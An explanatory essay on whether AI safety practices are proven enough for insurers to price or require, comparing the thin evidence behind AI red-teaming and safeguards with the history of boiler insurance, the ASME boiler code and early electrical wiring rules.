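# Whether AI has proven safety practices that insurers could reward

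## What it takes for an insurer to enforce a safety rule

Insurers can promote safety by basing the price of a policy, or the decision to offer one, on the precautions a customer takes. To do so, they need to know which precautions work and whether the customer has taken them. A boiler inspector can measure the plate thickness and shell diameter, then use a written rule to calculate a permitted pressure. Benjamin's *How To Find The Safe Pressure In Pounds Per Square Inch* gives a rule that permits about 59 pounds per square inch for a 32-inch wrought-iron boiler with quarter-inch plate and a single-riveted shell. An underwriter considering insuring an AI agent may learn only that the developer has "red-teamed" it, meaning that testers have tried to make it fail, and no rule converts that statement into a safe level of use.

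Even numerical results from red teaming are hard to interpret. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often cannot show which of two systems is safer, because studies differ in the attacks they try, the conditions they allow and how they decide what counts as success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of tools for judging whether attacks succeeded, which found no consensus on how to judge this.

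An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or making payments, as well as producing text. Many agents run on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A few companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train these models. Safeguards are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent or limit harm from AI systems, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a requirement that a person approve large payments. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that insurers already carry some of the risk from agents without having priced it, and that agents' capabilities appear to be outpacing their reliability.

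### How a policy rewards or requires precautions

The premium is what a customer pays for cover, and it reflects the loss the insurer expects. Underwriting is how the insurer decides whether to cover a customer, at what price and on what terms. Both definitions follow the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* published by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators.

A premium credit is a discount for a safety measure. Suppose a company has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, and the premium has to cover this plus the insurer's expenses and profit. If a safeguard halves the chance, the expected loss falls by $10,000, and the insurer can give a credit of that amount without losing money on average. If the safeguard does nothing, the same credit leaves the insurer $10,000 a year short on average, and the customer has less reason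 to look for a measure that works.

A policy condition is something the customer must do or maintain for the insurer to grant cover or pay a claim. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy. The insurer W.R. Berkley filed an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) criticises this wording because a plaintiff could trigger the exclusion merely by mentioning AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Because an insurer doesn't pay for excluded losses, it also gains nothing by checking the customer's precautions against them.

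Insurance can make accidents more likely because people tend to take less care once someone else bears the loss, which is called moral hazard. According to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers counter it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, pricing each customer's risk separately, monitoring behaviour, setting conditions and refusing claims from customers who break them. Some also pay for safety research. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), expects these efforts to outweigh moral hazard for frontier AI only under a carefully designed insurance mandate. The researchers Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff stress the limits of insurance as a regulator of AI safety.

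### From hazard to revised rule

Before an insurer can enforce a safety rule and keep it sound, several things have to happen in order:

1. Someone works out how the hazard causes harm.
2. Someone writes a rule that guards against it.
3. An inspector or auditor checks whether the customer complies.
4. The insurer makes price or cover depend on the result.
5. Claims show whether customers who follow the rule lose less than those who do not.
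6. The people who maintain the rule revise it in the light of those claims.

Insurers rarely do all of this themselves. According to CSIS, private bodies draft the model fire and building codes that American states and towns turn into law, and insurers then grade how rigorously each community enforces them and set prices accordingly. For steam vessels, Congress wrote much of the rule and the check into statute. *Regulation of Steam-Vessels*, a title of the US statutes, has separate sections on how thick boiler plate must be, how plates are inspected, how they are stamped and how people who counterfeit the stamps are punished. The stamp lets a later inspector rely on an earlier check. In private boiler insurance, the check can come with the policy. NAIC defines boiler and machinery cover as including inspection of the equipment.

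According to CSIS, the main obstacle to enforcing safety rules for AI is checking compliance. Insurers cannot see which models a customer runs, for what purposes, or whether the controls it claims to have exist. Better checking would solve that problem, but confirming that a company follows a rule helps the insurer only if the rule reduces risk. Learning from claims whether it does takes time. The market for cyber insurance, which covers losses such as data breaches, took roughly 20 years to mature by CSIS's estimate, and it never developed a reliable way to verify customers' controls.

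### Codified and validated practices

A safety practice is codified if it is stated as a rule precise enough for two competent inspectors to reach the same verdict. It is validated if there is evidence that following it reduces harm.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately absurd example of a precise but irrelevant definition, in which undesirable behaviour is any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Two inspectors would always agree on which responses qualify, but their agreement would have no bearing on safety. A realistic example is AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents. AIUC requires certification to the standard as a condition of cover, and every quarter third parties run structured tests of how the system behaves. CSIS describes the standard as auditable. But ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, became a named policyholder only in February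 2026, so insurers have had little time to learn from claims whether certified agents cause smaller losses.

Careful driving has the opposite problem. Hardly anyone doubts that it prevents crashes, but two inspectors applying the rule "drive carefully" could reach different results. Trout uses driving to separate activity (the miles a person drives) from care (the caution taken on each mile). Insurers can read the miles from an odometer, but Trout notes that they often find care harder to assess. An insurer that wants to pay for safety needs a practice that is both precisely defined and backed by evidence. Otherwise it may give a credit for a practice that doesn't work, or be unable to tell who deserves one.

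### Design, performance and process rules

Rules also differ in what they specify. A design rule specifies a property of the thing itself, such as the thickness of a plate. A performance rule specifies a result that the thing must achieve in a stated test. A process rule specifies what an organisation must do, such as keep a register of risks, but not the result.

These categories come from the study of regulation, where the names vary. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) separates rules that specify a technology from rules that specify only an end goal. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese also distinguishes rules aimed at one contributor to a problem from rules aimed at the whole problem. An order to put up a warning sign in a certain colour scheme commands one narrow action. A process rule also commands action, but it covers the whole problem by requiring the company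 to find and manage its own hazards. *Management-Based Regulation*, which Coglianese wrote with David Lazer, notes that earlier scholars had called this approach "mandated self-regulation", a name that reflects how much it leaves to the company. Few real rules fit one category exactly. The Mercatus Center quotes Coglianese and two co-authors, who place design and performance standards at opposite ends of a spectrum based on how much discretion the regulated company keeps.

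The type of safety rule determines what an insurer remains uncertain about. With a design rule, engineers work out what is safe before inspectors check for it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 1914 boiler code set a minimum strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch for one common grade of plate. The National Board's *Inspection of Riveted Boilers* (2018) still teaches inspectors this figure, which they don't need to derive. The usefulness of a performance rule depends on its test. If a rule required a model to refuse 99 percent of harmful requests, it would matter which requests the testers sent and whether they resembled those of real attackers. A process rule is the easiest to write for a technology that nobody fully understands, because it can be written without knowing what makes the technology safe. But an auditor can confirm that the risk register exists and is kept up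 to date and still not know whether accidents have become rarer.

### Four kinds of evidence

Support for a safety practice can come from a theory of how failures happen, controlled tests, field records, or evidence specifically about rare and severe failures.

With a good theory, an engineer can predict a rule's effects before anything breaks. The boiler regulation in the *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* lists ways a riveted joint can fail, such as the plate crushing in front of the rivets or the rivets shearing, and gives a formula for the joint's strength against each. The joint's efficiency is the lowest of these strengths divided by the strength of the solid plate. For AI, CSIS finds no widely accepted method of assessing a deployed system's risk in terms an underwriter could price.

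Controlled tests compare results with and without a practice under known conditions, and their value depends on their size. A safeguard might, for example, halve the rate of harmful responses from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that testers would need about 3,679 prompts (requests to the model) with the safeguard and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, they would detect it about 23 percent of the time.

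Skilled attackers who adapt as they go can learn more from fewer attempts, provided that they succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If it instead broke 85 percent of safe models, a failure would raise the odds by only 50 percent. An underwriter therefore needs to know how often the same testers break a model with a known weakness, a figure that developers almost never report.

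Insurers build their field record, a count of what happens in use, from claims, which show how often losses occur and how large they are. For AI, that record is thin and the losses vary enormously in size. CSIS cites losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market in 2025 and reported that most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

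Rare, severe failures need separate evidence because ordinary tests and short records will usually miss them. If a model gives a harmful response with probability *p* on each prompt, and the prompts are independent, the chance that *n* prompts produce no harmful response is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Kaur uses this formula to show how often a faulty model would pass a test with no harmful responses.

| True rate of harmful responses | Chance that 520 prompts reveal none | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
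|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A clean result on 520 prompts therefore supports a fairly strong claim about common harms. For rare harms, it shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 174, with 95 percent confidence, and only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur compares this to early drug approvals, which relied on the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety until failures such as thalidomide led to trials large enough to support companies' claims.

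### The question for AI insurance

Poor understanding of AI risk has kept insurance cover small but has not prevented it. Insurers such as CFC and Munich Re sell AI cover, though limits in this specialty market top out at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, which gives these examples in a paper, argues by analogy that no company would want to sell fire insurance if nobody had a basic understanding of whether wood, brick or concrete was more likely to burn down. That is too strong for AI, since the paper's own examples show that some insurers do sell cover.

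The CSIS paper recommends that governments license independent verification organisations to check AI systems against written standards. Its sponsor, Fathom, is a nonprofit that promotes such organisations. In the thought experiment, a verifier can tell the insurer whether a house is brick, but someone else has to establish that brick houses burn less often than wooden ones, and by how much. CSIS also proposes a national database of AI incidents, which could eventually provide some of that evidence. To set a premium credit today, an insurer needs to know whether anyone has shown, for each safeguard, that AI systems with it cause less harm than comparable systems without it.

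## How boiler rules were worked out and enforced

Boiler insurance is the best-known precedent for an insurer that enforces design rules, but most of the rules came after the insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, the first boiler insurer in the United States, opened in 1866. It wrote its own standards about 22 years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its boiler code in 1915. That code centres on a short formula for the pressure a boiler can safely hold.

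### Why a boiler bursts

A common type of factory boiler was a cylinder of iron or steel plates, rolled into shape and riveted together. The pressure of the steam inside tends to split the cylinder lengthwise.

To find the stress in the plate, imagine cutting a length *L* of the cylinder into two half-pipes. Steam at pressure *P* pushes the halves apart with a force of *P* × 2*R* × *L*, where *R* is the inside radius. Two strips of plate, one on each side, hold the halves together. Each has a thickness *t* and a length *L*. Dividing the force by the area of the two strips gives the stress:

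stress = (*P* × 2*R* × *L*) / (2 × *t* × *L*) = *PR* / *t*

The boiler bursts when the stress exceeds what the metal can bear. For solid plate, this limit is the tensile strength *TS*, the pull per square inch at which the metal breaks. A riveted seam is weaker, so engineers multiply the tensile strength by the joint's efficiency *E*, the fraction of the plate's strength that the seam keeps. They then divide by a factor of safety *FS* to leave a margin:

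permitted *P* = (*TS* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *FS*)

The seams that run around the cylinder carry half the stress of the lengthwise seams. Steam pressing on each end pulls on them with a force of *P* × π*R*², and a ring of metal with an area of about 2π*R* × *t* resists it, giving a stress of *PR* / 2*t*. The ASME code therefore lets the seams around the shell be half as strong as the lengthwise ones.

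The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprinted the 1914 edition of the code. Its pressure rule uses the same five quantities and takes the worst value of each, such as the minimum plate thickness in the weakest section of the shell. The factor of safety for new boilers is 5.

Suppose that a boiler has steel plates 3/8 inch thick with a tensile strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch (psi), which is the figure the code assumes for old steel of unknown strength. The joint keeps 70 percent of the plate's strength, and the radius is 30 inches. The permitted pressure is 55,000 × 0.375 × 0.70 / (30 × 5), or about 96 psi. Without the factor of safety, the formula gives a bursting pressure of about 481 psi. Small changes to the boiler have large effects:

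| Change to the example boiler | Permitted pressure |
|---|---|
| None | 96 psi |
| Corrosion removes 1/16 inch of plate | 80 psi |
| Corrosion removes half of the plate | 48 psi |
| The joint keeps 55 percent of the plate's strength | 76 psi |
| A row of tube holes leaves 37.5 percent of the plate's strength | 52 psi |
| The radius is 36 inches | 80 psi |

Engineers could measure or calculate everything in the formula except the factor of safety, which was a judgement about how much margin to leave for bad workmanship, wear and other things the formula omits. Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction* compares the factors that American states used in 1921. The states agreed on 5 for new boilers but differed on old ones. For a boiler more than 20 years old with overlapping plates at its lengthwise seam, Ohio used 4.5, California 5.5 and Massachusetts 6. If the example boiler were that old, Ohio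 would have allowed it 107 psi and Massachusetts 80 psi. Inspectors within each state could still reach the same verdict, because the state's rule specified the factor.

### What safety valves and pressure tests add

The formula sets a pressure limit, and safety valves release steam to keep the boiler within it. A spring holds each valve shut until the pressure reaches a set level. The ASME code requires the valves to be able to release all the steam the boiler can make without letting the pressure rise more than 6 percent above the limit.

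The code offers several ways to check that the valves have enough capacity. One is a design rule based on calculation. For most boilers other than those with water inside the tubes, the valves must release 5 pounds of steam an hour for each square foot of heating surface, so a boiler with 1,000 square feet needs a capacity of 5,000 pounds an hour. At 100 psi, the code rates a 3-inch valve that lifts 0.08 inches at 3,019 pounds an hour, so two are enough. Another way is a performance rule, which is tested by closing all other steam outlets, firing the boiler as hard as possible and seeing whether the pressure stays within the 6 percent limit.

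A safety valve works only if people don't tamper with it, and Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that users sometimes put bricks on the valves to raise the pressure. Even a working valve doesn't protect a boiler that has become too weak for its usual pressure. If corrosion thinned the example boiler's plate to a fifth of its original thickness, the shell would burst at 96 psi, just as the valve began to open. The valve also doesn't stop plates from overheating when the water runs low.

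The water-pressure test checks strength directly. The inspector fills the boiler with cold water and pumps it up to one and a half times the permitted pressure. Cold water is much safer than steam for this test because it doesn't turn to steam if the boiler tears. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* explains that when a working boiler tears, the hot water inside suddenly turns to steam and supplies most of the destructive force.

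But a boiler can pass the test after losing most of its strength. The example boiler could hold 481 psi when new and would be tested at 144 psi, so it would pass if it kept 30 percent of its original strength. In 1817, a British parliamentary committee had proposed a stricter rule that set safety valves to a third of the test pressure. Assuming the same factor of safety, that test would have caught any boiler that had lost more than 40 percent of its strength. Even then, a pass would show only that the boiler was strong enough on the day of the test, since its plates could keep corroding afterwards.

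### What engineers knew in 1866

The future founders of Hartford, the insurer now called HSB, belonged to the Polytechnic Club, a group of young businessmen who began meeting in 1857 to discuss science. HSB describes "widespread ignorance" then about why boilers exploded. Many people called explosions acts of God, and owners assumed they would sometimes lose a boiler and a worker or two. The club's idea was to sell insurance and inspection together. Insurance would give owners a reason to accept the inspector, and the insurer would lose money if the inspector did a poor job.

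The idea had English precedents, which Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* traces to a disastrous explosion in 1854. The next year, steam users in Manchester formed an association to inspect boilers, but it did not offer insurance. A company that offered both followed in 1859.

The best evidence of what engineers knew when Hartford opened comes from a paper that Edward Marten, chief engineer of a British boiler insurer, read in August 1866. Marten had collected records of 1,046 explosions, which killed 4,076 people, and sorted them by supposed cause:

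| Supposed cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Too uncertain to classify | 397 |
| Wear, corrosion or deteriorated plates and rivets | 145 |
| Excess pressure, for example from wedged safety valves | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes | 119 |
| Low water, mineral deposits or bad setting over the fire | 114 |
| Outside causes such as lightning | 9 |

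Nearly two fifths of the explosions had no usable explanation, and Marten thought many of the others were wrongly classified. Newspapers described the damage at length but usually left out the boiler's dimensions and working pressure. Private inspection associations published reports without saying where the explosions happened, so nobody could match them to other accounts.

Some people also wrongly believed that steam inside the boiler broke down into its component gases, which then exploded. In 1866 a Leicester jury accepted this explanation for an explosion that Marten attributed to a manhole weakening the shell. Another mistaken theory was that undisturbed steam became much hotter than its pressure implied, and that opening a valve then caused a sudden burst of evaporation. Marten doubted that this could raise the pressure enough to burst a boiler unless it was already close to its limit.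 He thought most explosions happened because the pressure rose gradually, or because the shell weakened until it could no longer hold the normal pressure.

British inquests did little to settle such disputes. They covered only fatal explosions, and coroners chose jurors who often knew nothing about engineering. Bartrip describes an 1869 inquest in which the jury wanted a scientific investigation but the coroner had no authority to pay for one. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that juries almost always returned a verdict of accidental death, which discouraged further inquiry.

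Hartford therefore began with a fairly good theory of boiler failure but poor statistics. Fitch reports that the founders based their first prices largely on judgement and partly on the English companies' limited experience. They charged between 1 and 1.5 percent of the insured sum each year, with higher rates for higher pressures. Cover of $4,000 for a two-boiler plant working at 80 psi would have cost $40 a year.

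### What Hartford's inspectors recorded

Hartford's inspections supplied some of the missing knowledge. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reports that in February 1869 the company's inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. They found 53 blistered plates, 45 cases of scale and other deposits, and 22 overloaded safety valves, three of which could not work at all. Of 14 faulty pressure gauges, eight were dangerous, presumably because a stoker who trusted one could exceed the pressure limit without knowing it.

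Only 84 of that month's examinations were internal, and only 18 boilers had a water-pressure test. During one internal examination, an inspector tapped a corroded plate with his hammer and knocked a hole through it. Hartford said it had found many similar cases in places where the law required yearly inspections. State and city inspectors there used only the water-pressure test, which did not reveal corrosion or scale.

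The company enforced safety through a policy condition, refusing to cover a boiler until the owner had put it in good repair. It does not seem to have relied much on discounts for particular safety features. Fitch, writing for the company's fiftieth anniversary in 1916, gives the basic premium as $25 per boiler, plus $2 for each $1,000 of cover, plus 10 cents per boiler for each $1,000 of cover, adjusted for the cost of inspecting in that district. Two boilers with $50,000 of cover would cost $160 before the adjustment. The formula does not depend on the boiler's joints, plate or valves. The company spent about half of its premium income on inspection.

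Twenty years after the *Scientific American* report, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company was inspecting on a much larger scale. Its magazine, *The Locomotive*, gives figures for November 1889 that can be compared with the earlier ones.

| | February 1869 | November 1889 |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers examined or visited | 332 | 9,204 |
| Defects found | 226 | 8,746 |
| Dangerous defects | 26 | 681 |
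| Boilers condemned or judged unsafe | 4 | 36 |
| Dangerous defects per 100 boilers | 7.8 | 7.4 |

The rate of dangerous defects barely changed over two decades of inspection. This could happen even if inspection made boilers safer, because boilers keep wearing out, new customers bring new defects, and inspectors may have learned to notice more. This makes it hard to judge safety from a count of defects, which doesn't show how many of the defective boilers would have exploded without inspection.

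People at the time misread Hartford's inspection totals, which counted the same boilers year after year and could include several dangerous defects in one boiler. *Steam*, a book that argued for boilers divided into small sections, reported that Hartford had inspected 799,582 boilers by January 1888 and found 93,022 dangerous defects. It concluded that if these boilers were typical, more than one in nine was dangerous.

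The records were more useful for working out what to specify. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates the Hartford Standards to 1888 and their adoption by the American Boiler Manufacturers Association to 1889. The manufacturers called them the Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications. HSB insured boilers without these standards for its first two decades, so its statement that they "quickly" became the specifications for boiler design is true only when measured from 1888.

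One of Hartford's later specifications added requirements that went beyond the formula. The formula always permitted higher pressure for stronger steel, but Hartford capped the strength of plates exposed to the fire at 65,000 psi, as American Machinist reported in 1897. Very strong steel tended to be brittle and could crack when workers hammered it into shape. Hartford also required a sample of the steel to stretch by 25 percent over a length of 8 inches, and to survive being bent double and hammered.

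### The crack that inspectors could not see

Brittle steel and rough hammering mattered most at a lap joint, where one plate overlaps the next and rivets pass through both. Rolling often left the last few inches of a plate straight, so workers bent them down with sledgehammers, usually while the metal was cold. This could start a small crack between the overlapping plates, and each change in pressure then bent the joint slightly and deepened the crack.

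The insurer knew about these cracks years before they caused its most famous disaster, a boiler explosion at an elevator factory in Rochester, New York, on 22 November 1897. The boiler was only four years old and was working at its usual pressure of 90 psi. The explosion killed the stoker and Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector who had entered the boiler room less than five minutes earlier to check the gauges and valves.

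Hartford's chief inspector blamed a crack hidden in the lap joint. In a letter that American Machinist printed, Hartford's president, J. M. Allen, said that the company had found several similar cases and that only cutting the boiler to pieces would have revealed this crack. Hartford had protested to boiler makers about the hammering and sent them printed warnings, but it went on insuring boilers with lap joints. Thousands were in use, so refusing them would presumably have lost it a great deal of business.

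A boiler in R. B. Grover & Company's shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded just before eight o'clock on the morning of 20 March 1905, while about 400 people were at work. The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) reports that the blast brought down part of the factory and that fire broke out within minutes. Many of the victims survived the collapse but could not get out before the flames reached them. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117.

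Hartford had insured and inspected the boiler since it was built in 1891. An inspector examined it in the maker's workshop, where it passed a water-pressure test at 150 psi. Another examined the inside on 28 December 1904, found no defects and pronounced it safe. The boiler then stood idle until the day before the explosion. A crack that grows as the pressure changes had little chance to grow during those weeks, so much of it was probably already there at the December inspection.

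The boiler was 72 inches in diameter, with plates 3/8 inch thick and two rows of rivets in its lap joints. If its steel had a strength of 55,000 psi and the joint kept 70 percent of that, it should have held about 400 psi. A factor of safety of 5 would have limited it to 80 psi, and the joint would have needed to lose four fifths of its strength to burst at that pressure. The fusible plug, a piece of soft metal that melts and lets out steam if the water falls too low, did not help either, because the water was at a proper level. Investigators found the plug intact.

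Five boiler experts at the inquest agreed with Hartford that nobody could have found the crack. Hartford had an obvious interest in saying so, and three of the experts worked for insurance companies, but the other two were state inspectors. District Attorney Asa French brought no charges and said that the person morally responsible was whoever had invented the lap-joint boiler.

The inspector at Brockton had done his job, but the rules he applied allowed a design whose worst defect he could not detect, so the solution was to change the design. Brockton is therefore a poor example of an insurer neglecting its inspections.

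### From Massachusetts to a national code

Massachusetts passed a law on boiler operation and inspection in 1907, after another boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Lynn. A five-member Board of Boiler Rules drafted a short set of requirements, including a 25 psi limit for cast-iron boilers. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* credits the engineering society with setting up the board, while other accounts credit the state.

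Ohio and Michigan soon had codes of their own, and manufacturers who sold across state lines had to meet each state's code. Brennan recounts that the head of a group campaigning for uniform boiler laws recalled seeing one boiler with 22 stamps on it. There was therefore a commercial reason for a national code as well as a safety one.

In September 1911, ASME appointed a committee to write boiler rules. Its members included boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, two professors and William Boehm, an insurance engineer. Its advisers represented boiler users, insurers and other interests. The committee submitted its final report in February 1915, although the first edition of the rules is dated 1914. The committee said that its main aim was safe boilers, but that it had also avoided "departing too widely from present practice" so as not to impose undue hardship. It recommended a permanent committee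 to revise the rules, with meetings at least once every two years.

The code restricted lap joints, the kind of seam that failed at Brockton. In new power boilers more than 36 inches in diameter, as Brockton's was, the lengthwise seam had to be a butt joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge with a strap riveted over each side. Smaller boilers could still have lap joints if they worked at no more than 100 psi.

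Old boilers were harder to regulate, because a strict rule would have forced owners to scrap thousands of them. The code forbade any pressure in a boiler once an inspector found a crack along a lengthwise joint, but inspectors could not find some cracks. California responded by lowering the pressure allowed in old lap-joint boilers as they aged. It also required a factor of safety of at least 5.5 if the boiler's age was unknown. These measures reduced the stress on any hidden cracks but did not reveal them.

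Several groups opposed the code. Some engineers and company officials thought it too complicated or too close to government regulation, according to ASME. Some manufacturers objected to limits on steam pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements for locomotives. The fiercest critic was John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in boiler manufacturing. In 1914 he protested to ASME against "state control of boiler design" and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

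Manufacturers in California worried that a national code would let eastern firms take over their market. Cook reports that the state's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after the code was adopted than in the previous ten, at prices 30 percent lower. This is fairly good evidence against the manufacturers' fear, but it doesn't prove that the code caused the growth, since those years included the First World War and a surge in industrial demand.

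The insurers who helped write California's rules also helped enforce them. Hartford had a representative on both of the committees that drafted the state's safety orders, in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and a second insurer sat on the Los Angeles committee. Under the California Industrial Accident Commission's draft, an insurer's regular inspections could replace the state's annual inspection on several conditions:

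- The insurer's own regulations had to match the state's orders.
- Its inspectors had to pass a state examination.
- It had to send the state a copy of each annual report within 21 days.
- It had to tell the state immediately when it refused or cancelled cover for a boiler, and why.

Without the last condition, an owner whose insurer had rejected a dangerous boiler could have kept using it uninsured. If a boiler passed, the inspector issued a certificate stating the permitted pressure, and the owner had to display the certificate under glass in the engine or boiler room.

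### Whether inspection and insurance prevented explosions

Boiler explosions became more common during much of the period in which boiler insurance grew. Bartrip counts 104 recorded explosions in Britain in the 1840s, 248 in the 1850s and 483 in the 1860s. Better recording and the spread of steam power each explain part of the increase, but deaths between about 1840 and 1869 rose faster than the horsepower of stationary engines.

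American figures are rougher. More than 2,000 boilers exploded during the 1880s, according to ASME, and about 100,000 were in service by 1890. Dividing the average of about 200 explosions a year by the 1890 count gives a yearly rate of about 1 in 500 boilers. The true rate was probably higher, because fewer boilers were in use earlier in the decade and some explosions went unrecorded. Cook estimates that there were 300 to 400 violent explosions a year in the early 1900s, with 400 to 500 deaths. Without a yearly count of boilers, it is impossible to tell from these totals whether the explosion rate per boiler was falling.

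Fitch says that inspection lowered the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes on losses, and that cutting inspection risked a large increase. But he gives no explosion rate for uninsured boilers, which would be needed to judge the insurers' contribution. Cook recounts that the engineer Robert Thurston, ASME's first president, assumed that every uninspected boiler was defective.

Even a large difference in explosion rates between insured and uninsured boilers could mislead, because careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance. Suppose that each year 1 in 1,000 boilers with careful owners explodes, compared with 3 in 1,000 with careless owners, and that inspection changes neither rate. If 90 percent of insured owners are careful but only 40 percent of uninsured owners are, the explosion rate is 1.2 per 1,000 for insured boilers and 2.2 per 1,000 for uninsured ones. The insured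 rate is almost half lower, even though insurance prevented no explosions.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company covered boilers only after repairs and condemned the worst ones. If an owner kept using a condemned boiler and it later exploded, the explosion would count as uninsured, making the comparison between insured and uninsured boilers more misleading. Insured and uninsured boilers also did different work. The explosions Hartford listed for November 1889 include three at sawmills, three on vessels and two involving farm engines. Fitch found more explosions per boiler at sawmills than at street railway and power companies, and attributed this partly to poor care. A fair comparison would match boilers by age, design, pressure and use, and would follow every boiler whose owner applied for insurance, including those the insurer turned away.

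There is stronger evidence that inspections caught real hazards. If an inspector's hammer went through a plate, the boiler was clearly unsafe, and no comparison group was needed to show it. The argument for butt joints was similarly direct, since they removed the overlap that concealed cracks. Of the four kinds of evidence, boiler rules had strong theory, good tests of materials and a long field record of defects, but little measurement of how many explosions each rule prevented.

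Most railway locomotive boilers were uninsured, and their accident record was very bad. A few years before Fitch wrote, the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, began requiring its approval for their design, construction and inspection. Fitch reports a noticeable fall in locomotive explosions afterwards. Because the requirement covered careless railways as well as careful ones, the fall is better evidence for compulsory rules and inspection than a low explosion rate among Hartford's customers, who chose to buy insurance, would be. But Fitch had only a year or two of figures and could not use them to separate the effect of better design from that of more frequent inspection.

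## How wiring rules and equipment tests were worked out

Hartford insured boilers for about two decades before it wrote standards for their design. Fire insurers wrote rules for electric lighting much sooner, because owners were installing it in buildings that the insurers already covered. The first rules date from October 1881, five months after Thomas Edison assured New York's insurers that his system could not start a fire.

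### The first electrical fires and the first rules

Early electric lights were either arc lamps or incandescent lamps. An arc lamp sent current across a gap between two carbon rods, which burned in the open and could drop hot particles. An incandescent lamp, the kind Edison sold, heated a thin filament inside a closed glass bulb. Both needed wires, which could start a fire if they carried too much current or touched another conductor.

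Edison's letter described his system as "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". The textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* quotes the letter and counts at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of that year. Atkinson, president of a factory mutual (an insurer owned by the factories it covered), recalls in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900) arc-light installations with naked wires, sometimes one directly above the other. He reports that fires were very frequent in the first year, though none caused a very heavy loss.

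In January 1882, Edison Electric Light Co's *Bulletin #1* complained that fires from competitors' arc lights had prejudiced insurers against electric light in general. That December, another company bulletin counted 78 deaths and 2,571 fires caused by gas. These totals were a weak defence because many more buildings used gas than electric light, so the fair comparison was fires per building.

The New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"* fits on one page. Wires had to have 50 percent more conductivity than the lights required, a margin much like a boiler's factor of safety. Wires for arc lights had to be 8 inches apart, and those for incandescent lights 2½ inches. Arc lamps needed glass globes closed at the bottom to catch falling carbon. Anyone who wanted to use electric light had to send the insurers at least three feet of the wire, with an electrician's certificate stating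 how much current it could carry.

Inspectors could check the spacing with a ruler, but they might disagree on whether a wire had a double coat of "some approved material", because the rules gave no criteria for approval. According to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999), the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, adopted the New York rules in 1882.

### How wire size and fuses limit heat

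A current *I* flowing through a wire of resistance *R* produces heat at a rate of *I*²*R*. Thicker wires have less resistance, so they can carry more current while producing the same heat. The wire warms up until it loses heat as fast as the current produces it. The rise in temperature is roughly proportional to the rate of heating, so doubling the current makes the rise about four times as large.

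By 1896, American insurers and lighting companies disagreed about how far to let the temperature of wires rise. The minutes of that year's National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules record the advice of A. E. Kennelly, a consulting engineer who had measured the heating of wires in wooden moulding. He considered a wire safe if a person could keep a hand closed around it, which is possible up to about 50°C. At a summer temperature of 30°C, that allows a rise of 20°C.

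The table compares the limits the delegates discussed, for a copper wire nearly half an inch thick (No. 0000). The minutes give currents for the two American limits, and the other currents follow from the first row and the square rule.

| Limit | Temperature rise | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting companies' and factory mutuals' codes | 10°C | 175 amperes |
| National Board of Fire Underwriters' code | roughly 14°C | 218 amperes |
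| British Board of Trade rules | 17°C | about 226 amperes |
| Kennelly's hand test | 20°C | about 247 amperes |
| Proposal by S. D. Greene of General Electric | 30°C | about 303 amperes |

Copper was expensive, and Greene said customers did not want to buy more than they needed. Kennelly thought the British limit was good and said it left a margin of about 20 percent in current for overloads. The margin below his hand test is closer to 10 percent by the square rule.

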